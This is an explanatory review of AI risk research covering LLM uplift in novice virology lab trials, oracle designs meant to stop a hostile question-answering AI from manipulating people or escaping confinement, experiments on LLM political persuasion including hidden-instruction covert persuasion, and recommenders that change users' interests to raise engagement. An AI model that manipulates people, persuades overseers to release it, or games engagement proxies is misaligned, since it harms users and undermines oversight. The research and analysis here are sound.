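Written tests don't measure physical laboratory work. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Researchers then tested novices in a real laboratory, and one of them recalls the o3 result in a METR post (2026).

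*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that trial, the largest of its kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without human guidance for eight weeks in summer 2025, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that together imitate building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous exchanges) switched off. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had made them.

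The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, copying DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) did so. In the cell-growing task alone, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

So few people finished that the trial could have missed a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size would miss a doubling of the odds almost two times in three. They therefore pooled all the tasks in a further analysis, devised after seeing the results, and estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models make success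 less likely, to 2.62. The model group also got further on average, and at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people in that group completed the step.

Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. This fits a common explanation for the result, that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by watching and practising. Between weeks two and eight, participants with models came to think the models had helped them less, while those without models came to think one would have helped them more.

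*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks, challenges part of this explanation. It looked at how participants chose which of the supplied materials to combine and how to combine them, a step that needs no manual skill. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as requesting the right materials, but many of them had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used a combination and method that could have worked. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate at the bench was as high as 41%, rather than 21%, and poor manual skill explains fewer of the failures than it had seemed to.

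Bad advice from the models was therefore part of the problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. A repeat of the trial would probably find a larger effect, but we don't know how much larger. The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory, in which case better advice would help the rest less than the 41% suggests.

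AISI's evidence suggests more uplift than the trial by Hong and colleagues. AISI says novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link for growing cells. AISI gives no figures for its laboratory findings, so the trial deserves more weight for models of that period.

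### Do the newer results settle the dispute?

Newer results show that novices are considerably better at finding, combining and applying written knowledge when they have a language model as well as a search engine, so the early null results no longer apply to that kind of work. It is still uncertain whether a model makes them much more likely to succeed in making a weapon, because the best laboratory trial used models that are more than a year old and most participants failed with or without them.

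Inexperience may also be less of a barrier to misuse than people assume. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills. They base this on the professional experience of several scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, rather than on a trial. But it is consistent with one of Hong and colleagues' surprising findings, that more than half of the novices with only the internet learned to grow cells, a task many had expected to depend on a mentor.

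Developers now assume that the barrier has fallen, but cannot prove it. Anthropic uses two thresholds that roughly match Sandbrink's distinction. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage, and the higher one if it can replace the few specialists needed to design new weapons. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed the lower threshold, though the company says it is hard to be sure, and concludes that the model has not crossed the higher one. According to Notebookcheck, OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra "High" for biological and chemical risk, which is below OpenAI's top level.

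These assessments rest on small panels. Biologists who worked with Mythos 5.1 gave it a median of 2 out of 4 for uplift, which means that it saves an expert significant time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Of three chemists, two rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it zero. In a separate exercise, specialists and general biologists used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease, and graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart. Seven of the nine participants thought the task impossible without the model, but no team tried it that way, so their opinion is the only evidence.

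The panels' reports also suggest that trained people working just outside their own field may gain most. The model made scaling errors of an order of magnitude and gave doses that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge it caught such errors, and others carried them forward. A novice gets help with more steps than an expert does, but is also more likely to be misled. Trials that test only novices could miss the larger danger, which may come from trained people outside their field. I would put most weight on this gap, because the public laboratory evidence concerns beginners, while the five cases that Anthropic reported involved scientists.

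### Leaving the dangerous part out

An engineer can make many narrow machines safer by removing a dangerous function. This is harder with a broad system, because the knowledge useful for an attack is also useful in medicine. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes how researchers used protein models during the COVID-19 pandemic to predict how well variants of the virus would spread and escape immunity, and to speed up work on vaccines. Someone who wanted a virus to escape immunity would also want these predictions.

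Filtering the training data is the most direct test of whether beneficial and harmful uses can be separated. Developers delete dangerous material from the text before pre-training, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) did this for text on biology with both kinds of use. The resulting language models kept their general abilities but did badly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats. They also resisted attempts to restore that knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million words and word fragments. Such resistance matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain.

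This is good evidence that a developer can remove a dangerous subject without ruining the model's other abilities, but not that the developer can remove only the dangerous part of the subject. A model can lose much of what it knows about viruses and still do well on tests of history, law or programming, but a vaccine researcher would notice the loss. AISI also considers it unclear how targeted and effective filtering can be in practice.

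Filtering the training data of biological design tools can be a blunt way to prevent misuse. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes people, animals and plants. The developers of the protein model ESM3-open excluded a large set of viral proteins. These exclusions also make the models less useful to people who study human viruses for good reasons. The protection may not last, since researchers have improved some of Evo 2's hazardous abilities by training it further on the excluded genomes.

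The same paper cites work on language models with up to 1.8 billion weights, in which filtering reduced ability in the excluded subject more as the models grew. This is encouraging, because larger models might be expected to infer the missing knowledge from related subjects, but the models tested are tiny by current standards. A user can also paste the missing material into a request, or let a model with web access look for it.

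Filtering training data is least effective at removing general skills. The novices' gains in Zhang and colleagues' study seemed to come more from the correction of major errors than from explanations or extra research. Reviewers of Mythos 5.1 praised its summaries of scientific literature and its grasp of logistics. No developer could delete the text that teaches a model to spot a mistake, compare papers or plan a project, because that text is spread across every subject in the training data.

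## How a question-answering system can manipulate people

A question-answering system can manipulate people through answers that change what they believe or do, and they may never notice. This can happen to people who have no harmful aim, unlike those who ask a model for help with a weapon. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) considered whether a superhuman AI would be safe if it could only answer questions, and concluded that even this kind of AI, called an oracle, would be hard to control.

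People often confuse three ways in which an oracle's answers could manipulate someone. In directed persuasion, an operator tells the system to change people's minds. In trained influence, developers select answers, or versions of the system, based on how people react to the answers. In a self-fulfilling prediction, an honest forecast comes true because people act on it, even if nobody intended that. Directed persuasion and self-fulfilling predictions can come from a system with no goals. Trained influence always involves a preference for some reactions over others, but that preference may be in the selection procedure rather than in the model that writes the answers.

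### Scoring answers by how people react

The classic argument about trained influence began as a reply to Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had suggested building advanced AI as a tool like Google Maps. The program would predict the outcome of each possible action, score the outcomes by what the user asked for, and display the best plan. The user would then decide whether to follow it. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012) objected that the display step hides much of the difficulty.

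A very good plan may be too complicated for anyone to check. If a chess computer recommends a pawn move, the full reason may be a tree of billions of move sequences. If an oracle recommends a DNA sequence as a cancer cure, biologists may be unable to confirm that the resulting protein folds as the oracle predicts. Designers would therefore want plans that users can understand. But a program that optimizes for understanding has to predict what the user will believe after reading each possible explanation, and include that prediction in the score it uses to choose among them.

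In an example Yudkowsky borrows from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that the patient will certainly die soon, because it predicts that the patient will despair at this answer and commit suicide. The suicide would make the answer accurate and get rid of the disease at no cost.

If the program optimizes for good outcomes rather than true beliefs, a useful lie can score well. If it optimizes for the user's happiness, it may do best by persuading the user to take drugs. *Tools versus agents*, an essay on the same proposal, argues that if human approval of summaries determines which plan is chosen, a plan to kill everyone could rank first under the summary "cure all humans".

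These examples show which answers would score best in an unlimited search, and a real system may never find any that elaborate. The argument also doesn't apply to a route planner that ranks routes by travel time and shows the fastest, because the ranking doesn't depend on how drivers react. A milder form of it applies to chatbots trained on users' approval, which can learn to flatter.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

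A forecaster can cause harm even if it doesn't score anyone's reaction. In an invented example, a forecaster publishes the chance of a run on a bank. If the forecast is below 20%, depositors stay calm and a run happens 5% of the time. If it is above 20%, they rush to withdraw their money and a run happens 99% of the time.

Forecasts of 5% and 99% are both accurate. Across 100 such banks, a forecaster who always published 5% would see about five runs, and one who always published 99% would see about 99. Both would be perfectly calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as their forecasts imply.

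The logarithmic penalty, averaged as in the earlier rain example, nevertheless favors one of them.

| Published forecast | Chance of a run after publication | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.20 |
| 10% | 5% | 0.22 |
| 50% | 99% | 0.69 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.06 |

The 99% forecast has the lowest penalty because a nearly certain event is easier to predict than one that happens one time in twenty. Squared error gives the same ranking, with about 0.010 for the 99% forecast and 0.048 for the 5% forecast. A developer who tried several versions of the forecaster in public and kept the one with the best record would therefore keep the version that causes runs, even if none of the versions had a goal.

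This pressure favors predictable outcomes, whether good or bad. If a reassuring forecast cut the chance of a run to 0.5%, its expected penalty would be only 0.03, and the same developer would end up keeping a forecaster that calms depositors. A good record in one field would therefore be weak evidence of what the same selection method would do in another.

Perdomo and colleagues (2020) named the general problem performative prediction. They call a prediction performatively stable if no other prediction would better fit the outcomes that the original prediction produces. A prediction is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each prediction is scored against the outcomes it would itself produce. The forecasts of 5% and 99% are both stable, but only 99% is optimal. "Optimal" here refers only to error, not to whether the result is good for anyone.

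Suppose a developer repeatedly retrains a forecaster on the latest records, treating them as fixed facts. If the first forecast is 10%, runs occur 5% of the time, so the next forecast is 5%. If the first forecast is 30%, runs occur 99% of the time, so the next forecast is 99%. The developer never selects a forecaster for causing runs, but a bad first forecast still leads to a self-confirming panic. Selecting forecasters by their accuracy after publication is worse, because it favors the 99% forecast whatever the first forecast was.

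A system that answers in words has more room to influence events than one that answers with a single number. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) warns that an oracle designed to give the answer most likely to come true may choose wording that makes it come true. It adds that someone who asks about future risks usually wants a prediction that people can prevent from coming true. If an oracle predicts that a bridge will collapse and engineers repair it in time, the warning was useful, but scoring the oracle on what happened after publication would count its forecast as wrong.

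### Oracle designs that remove the incentive

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes two designs meant to work even if the oracle is hostile. It assumes that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that escaping confinement would earn it the highest possible reward, and that at least one of its possible answers would lead to escape. Such an oracle is an agent, even though it can act only by giving answers. These assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, but the paper mentions informal games in which a person playing the oracle was surprisingly successful at persuading a human supervisor to release it.

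In their counterfactual oracle, software occasionally hides an answer from everyone, waits to see what happens, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. At all other times the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before anyone reads its answer. Its reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where o is the answer, F is the quantity it predicts, S is a score such as −(F − o)², and I is 1 if the software hid the answer and 0 otherwise. A hidden answer cannot affect F through its readers, so the oracle does best by giving the value it would expect if nobody read the answer. If banks without a published forecast also suffer runs 5% of the time, the best answer in the bank example is 5%. On the occasions that count, a forecast of 99% would have an expected logarithmic penalty of about 4.4, compared with 0.06 when depositors could read it.

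Armstrong and O'Rourke tried a simple version on 26 fictional companies, whose profits ranged from 0 to 25 when nobody saw the forecast. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. So a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The oracle was a small neural network that learned only from hidden forecasts. Its error on those fell to zero, but its published forecasts stayed wrong. A published forecast of 10.5 for that company would have come true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, but the network was not trained to find such forecasts.

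For warnings, this kind of error is acceptable and even desirable, because people want to know what will happen if they do nothing. An investor who wants to know next quarter's actual profit is worse off. The design has other costs too:

- The oracle learns only from hidden answers. If the software hides one answer in a hundred, users must ask about a hundred questions for each one that trains the oracle, and on that occasion they go without an answer.
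- The software must be able to check the outcome without human help. An oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment will work only if someone tests the treatment when the answer stays hidden.
- Users who lose an answer must not put the same question to a second oracle. The first could anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* suggests a variant in which the hiding happens only in the world model that the oracle uses for planning. Users can then still get real answers, but safety depends on setting up the planning model correctly.

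Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a short list of answers that its operators consider safe. An oracle that can only pick from a list of 32 stocks, for example, cannot make a clever argument. Operators can easily undermine this restriction. If they trust messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, they may be tempted to ask two oracles for 5 bits each. The two halves could be dangerous when combined, even if each is harmless alone. The oracle's reward must also depend only on its current answer, or it could spread a harmful plan over many answers.

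Limiting an oracle to a short list of answers does little to prevent self-fulfilling predictions. In the bank example, it could still start a run by saying "yes". Armstrong and O'Rourke accept this and advise asking only questions whose best answer stays the same after people hear it. Asking which stock will do best is suitable if naming the stock that was already going to win only makes it rise further, but not if any stock would come top once named, because the oracle would then be deciding the result rather than predicting it. Operators can't always tell these cases apart, because that requires knowing how people will react.

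If the oracle chooses from a short list, operators can ask it questions with no clear right answer. To learn which research project to fund, for example, they could fund the oracle's choice and one picked at random, then reward the oracle by how much better its choice turned out. Judges can compare the results subjectively, but this brings human reactions back into the score, so the only protections against manipulation are the short list and ending the reward after each answer.

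*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* allows users to read every answer and deals with the effects of publication explicitly. The predictor treats publication as an intervention, an outside change to the world whose consequences it can forecast. For each candidate forecast q, the scaffold asks how likely a run would be if it published q. A candidate is consistent if the predictor returns the same number:

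q = Q(run, given that the scaffold publishes q)

In the bank example, 5% and 99% pass this test, while 30% fails because publishing it would make a run 99% likely. The scaffold then chooses between the consistent forecasts by explicit rules that people can audit. If the rule is to choose the forecast with the lower predicted chance of harm, the scaffold would select 5%. The scaffold can also withhold an answer if publishing it would raise the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm) too far above what they would be if it published nothing. If the chance of a run is 5% when nothing is published, publishing 99% raises the log-odds by about 7.5, and publishing 5% does not raise them.

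Sometimes no forecast is consistent. Suppose a forecast of 20% or more leads the government to guarantee deposits, which cuts the chance of a run to 5%, while any lower forecast leaves the chance at 30%. No forecast then matches the resulting chance of a run. The paper suggests that the scaffold could publish the forecast that comes closest to consistency, which here is just under 20%, about 10 points too low. But publishing 30% would lead the government to guarantee deposits, which would prevent most runs. Under the paper's proposal, the scaffold could also use safety as a criterion, so somebody has to decide in advance whether safety or consistency comes first.

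This design gives up less usefulness than the two oracles do, and it lets an auditor see the choice between a calm forecast and an alarming one. But the predictor has to forecast the effects of its own answers, which is hard to learn from ordinary data. The paper suggests setting up toy situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. People also have to define the harm correctly, and withholding an answer has to be safer than giving one. Withholding may not be safer for a forecaster that publishes every month, because depositors could take a sudden silence as bad news. The paper says cases where silence is risky need separate analysis.

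### How persuasive are language models?

None of these designs would stop an operator who wants to persuade people. The large experiments of 2025 and 2026 mostly test directed persuasion, in which researchers tell a model which opinion to argue for and measure how far people move toward it. None of them tests self-fulfilling predictions.

In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the UK each talked with one of 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. On average, the models moved them 9.4 points further than a control group. The paper estimates that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points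 if they disagreed at first. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled people in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. In a separate test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking with an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking with a canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

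The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made a model write at human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. The restriction also cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims for 75%. The effect of the restriction fits well with the idea that the claims themselves persuaded people, but it doesn't prove it, because the restriction changed length, speed and content together.

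#### Persuasiveness and accuracy

Models that make more claims also tend to make more false ones. In the 2025 experiments, 81% of the models' 466,769 claims were accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to persuade with information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive conditions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

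When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to invent information, its share of false claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. The falsehoods look more like a by-product of making a great many claims than the reason it persuades people. They are still a concern, because people don't seem to notice them. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05, where 1 would be perfect) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

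#### Persistence

Most of a single conversation's effect fades within months, though some of it can last. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When the 2026 researchers contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity test, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

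#### Ordinary use

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to have a political conversation. A company that wanted to influence its users would first have to bring up the subject. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and people noticed at once.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a subtler attempt. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 registered voters from three US states four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Other participants used the same chatbot without those instructions, and some of them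 had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary), which is barely distinguishable from zero, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, this would correspond to a shift of about 1 percentage point from the hidden persuasion and 21 from the open conversation.

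Hidden persuasion had less effect than an open conversation partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was meant to persuade never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters. Even among people who received an argument because of the hidden instructions, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068, less than a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. A passing remark is probably a weak form of persuasion. The median hidden attempt contained 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

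Users of the persuasive chatbot were also somewhat more likely to think it biased and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that used stronger persuasion would probably influence users more but also lose more of them.

This is better evidence about covert persuasion in everyday use than any survey experiment, and it suggests that a simple change to a chatbot's instructions would have a much smaller effect than the headline figures imply. The study didn't test a model trained specifically to persuade, and participants knew they were being studied. People who bring up politics themselves could also give a chatbot a better opportunity to persuade them. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for late September 2026, when elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude. That share is small, but such conversations may matter more in a close election.

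#### A test closer to trained influence

One part of the 2025 experiments resembles the planner Yudkowsky described. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the other person's mind. At each turn, a language model then wrote at least 12 possible replies, and software sent the one predicted to change the person's mind the most. As with the chess player, the aim came from the selection procedure rather than from the model that wrote the replies.

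With open-weight models, this selection raised persuasiveness by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, though nobody had asked for less accuracy. The persuasiveness of a model small enough to run on a laptop rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the GPT-4o of August 2024. The researchers also trained models to imitate successful conversations, without selecting replies by their predicted effect. This raised accuracy by 4.9 points and made no clear difference to persuasiveness.

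The comparison supports the view that selecting outputs for their effects is more dangerous than imitation, even imitation of persuasive conversations. But the researchers were trying to change minds, so the comparison doesn't show that a model rewarded for something else, such as approval, would learn to change them. The gain was also much smaller, about 0.6 points, for models that companies had already trained extensively, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar to give the software much choice.

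## Narrow optimizers and the proxies they pursue

A superhuman Go engine harms nobody, but a much less impressive recommender might, because their scores depend on different things. The Go engine's score depends only on the board, so the engine can raise it only by finding better moves. A recommender's score depends on what people do, such as clicking, replying or watching to the end. The recommender can raise its score by finding posts that suit people as they are, or by changing people so that they click more. A stronger recommender may become better at changing people as well as at finding posts that suit them.

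Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, analyse the problem with causal diagrams. In their diagram of a recommender, arrows lead from a recommendation to the user's interests, from those interests to later clicks, and from the clicks to the reward. If different interests would bring more clicks, the system gets more reward by changing the user's interests. A similar diagram of a Go engine would have arrows from moves to the board and from the board to the result, but would not include anyone's interests.

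Users' interests belong in the recommender's diagram even though no platform records them directly. Suppose Alice and Bob both clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she likes politics and Bob because his friends are in the photos. The system's records of them are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. An engineer could hide past clicks from the system, but then it would have no way to learn what anyone likes.

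Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a recommender exploits "user tampering" if it ever makes a recommendation that the same training would not have taught it to make if recommendations did not change users' interests. Kenton and colleagues use a similar test for agents, based on whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects.

### How a feed ranks posts

A feed usually chooses among posts by predicting what the user would do with each one. The software multiplies the chance of each action by a weight, which the operator sets, and adds up the results:

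score = (weight of a click × chance of a click) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

In an invented example, a click has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 10.

| Post | Chance of a click | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 + 0.50 = 0.60 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25 |

The formula ranks Post A first even if users say they would rather see B, because it has no term for what users say they want. B would come first only if a reply's weight were below 1.25. Perhaps A insults a politician and B explains a new tax. An operator who chose a weight of 10 to encourage conversation would then have decided, perhaps without noticing, to rank the insult above the explanation. This can happen even if the model's predictions are perfectly accurate. As with the chess network, the goal comes from the rule that engineers put around the model.

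Real feeds use longer versions of this sum. In code that X published in May 2026, a model predicts the probability of each kind of engagement with a post, and the final score is a weighted combination of these predictions. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post about the published weights, says that a like has a weight of 0.5 and each predicted second spent on a post has a weight of 0.004, so 125 predicted seconds add as much to the score as a like predicted with certainty. Five further adjustments follow the sum.

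The weights can be more lopsided than in the invented example. *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reported weights from 2023 that counted one reply as much as 27 retweets or 54 likes. The formula took some account of what users disliked by giving a high weight to the predicted chance of negative feedback, such as a click on "not interested", as the Knight First Amendment Institute noted in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm*. But a user who dislikes a post and scrolls past it sends no such signal.

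Stronger optimization can make a poor proxy more harmful. Suppose a post's engagement is the sum of its quality and its provocativeness, both follow bell curves, and provocativeness varies twice as much from post to post. If the two are unrelated, the most engaging posts are still somewhat better than average, though provocativeness accounts for four fifths of their extra engagement. If better posts tend to be less provocative, with a correlation below −0.5, the most engaging posts are worse than average. They also get worse as the pool grows, because a larger pool contains more extreme posts. The same proxy might do little damage when a feed picks from ten posts and a lot when it picks from millions.

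### The planning horizon

A system that optimizes over a longer period can score higher by giving up clicks today for more next week, whereas a ranker that scores each post by its immediate result cannot. In another invented example, a feed can hold a user's engagement at 0.25 units a day. It can instead spend five days showing posts that the user doesn't much like yet, which lowers engagement to 0.15 a day but develops a taste that raises it to 0.60 a day from then on.

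| Days counted | Total from holding | Total from investing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 1.50 | 1.35 |
| 7 | 1.75 | 1.95 |
| 30 | 7.50 | 15.75 |

The investment lowers reward by 0.10 a day for five days and then raises it by 0.35 a day, so investing increases total reward for any system that looks at least seven days ahead. Many reinforcement learners also use a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which they multiply the value of a reward for each day of delay. Over 30 days, investing increases the discounted total if the discount factor is above about 0.74. A one-step ranker has a discount factor of zero, so it never invests. The calculation doesn't show whether the new taste is good for the user, because the totals would be the same for a love of opera as for permanent outrage.

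Three studies show learners behaving in roughly this way, but all three used simulated people, and the researchers decided how those people would respond.

Kasirzadeh and Evans had a learner recommend 30 posts to each user, choosing each post from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. The researchers added a rule that posts from the opposing side make partisan users more likely to click on their own side's posts. With left-wing users, the learner spent roughly the first quarter of the recommendations testing their tastes and the second quarter showing mainly right-wing posts, which got few clicks. It then switched to left-wing posts for the rest. It did the reverse with right-wing users and gave centrists what they already liked.

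This is a clear case of investment, but a much cruder policy earned similar totals by choosing sources at random for ten rounds and then sticking with the most successful one. The learner therefore gained little from polarizing its users, though it settled on the same strategy each time the researchers retrained it. The rule about opposing posts is also debatable. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) report in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* that field experiments showing people more content from the other party have found both increases and decreases in polarization.

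Carroll and colleagues compared long-horizon and one-step recommenders on simulated users whose tastes drift toward whatever they expect to enjoy in their feeds. The long-horizon system got more total engagement (7.49, compared with 5.71), but its users' tastes had shifted. Judged by their initial tastes, the items they chose were worth −0.08 in total, compared with 1.99 for the one-step system.

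The one-step system also pushed tastes in the same direction, though less strongly. A short horizon removes the incentive to change people's tastes for later gain, but recommendations can still change them. Carroll and colleagues deliberately made users with certain tastes more predictable, so that a recommender would gain by shifting people toward those tastes. They acknowledge that real settings may not have this property.

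*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* shows how the training process can introduce a long horizon. In its simplest test, a learner repeatedly chooses whether to give up half a point now to gain a full point on the next turn. Ordinary one-step learners almost never made this trade. The researchers then added an outer loop, which trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of the resulting learners made the trade, although each still optimized only its immediate reward between replacements.

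The same outer loop had a similar effect in a simulated news service. Predictions became accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. This difference appeared only among learners that were right more than 60% of the time, so weak systems may not show a problem that stronger ones have.

One type of one-step learner failed the simple test even without an outer loop. In three of five runs, it gave up immediate reward for later reward 80% to 90% of the time. Its consecutive choices were usually the same, so when it gave up reward, it was often also collecting the reward for having done so before. It wrongly credited that reward to its current choice. Engineers therefore can't rely on a discount factor of zero to rule out this behavior.

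Commercial feeds have outer loops too. Platforms run trials on live users to find the ranking algorithms that keep people coming back, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) note in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content*. The field experiments described below measure what engagement ranking shows people and whether it changes their views. None of them tests the harder question of whether the platforms' trials have favored rankers that change their users.

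### What engagement ranking shows people

The code behind a feed reveals little about what any user will see. X released its ranking and filtering code in August 2026, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* (2026), but a user's feed also depends on what people post and whom they follow. Researchers learn more by comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows the latest posts from accounts the user follows.

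Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, compared X's algorithmic and chronological feeds in the summer of 2023, without X's cooperation. Several hundred users ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts they would see in each feed, giving about 268,500 posts from each. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. News organizations accounted for 11% of posts in the algorithmic feed and 27% in the chronological one, while political activists accounted for 27% and 22%. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, and liberal posts made up 33% and 32%.

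In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about each tweet. The tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger than the latest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Readers also said these tweets left them feeling worse about those opponents, by 0.17.

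The same survey tested how well engagement works as a proxy for what users say they want. Compared with tweets in the chronological feed, users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but its political tweets lower (by 0.18). Twitter's own trials had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm, so an operator who looked only at usage would have judged it a success.

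This is good evidence about content because the comparison accounts for whom each user chose to follow. But the sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and reading 20 tweets while answering a questionnaire is unlike ordinary scrolling. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which studies the risks of badly specified objectives, funded the study. Milli and colleagues declared no competing interests and published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance.

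Users' stated preferences are an imperfect target too. When Milli and colleagues used them to rerank the 20 or so tweets, anger and hostility fell. But almost all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The pool was small, and half of it came from the engagement algorithm, so a platform with millions of posts might do better.

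The reason engagement ranking favors hostile posts is also unclear. It may do so mainly by promoting political posts in general. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts on X got more engagement than other posts, but those that expressed strong hostility to the other party or to democratic norms got no more engagement than moderate political ones.

### What feeds do to people's beliefs

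An angrier feed does not necessarily make people angrier or change their minds. Most experiments on whether it does measure affective polarization, meaning dislike of people in the opposing party. They often use a "feeling thermometer", which asks people to rate their warmth toward each party from 0 to 100 degrees.

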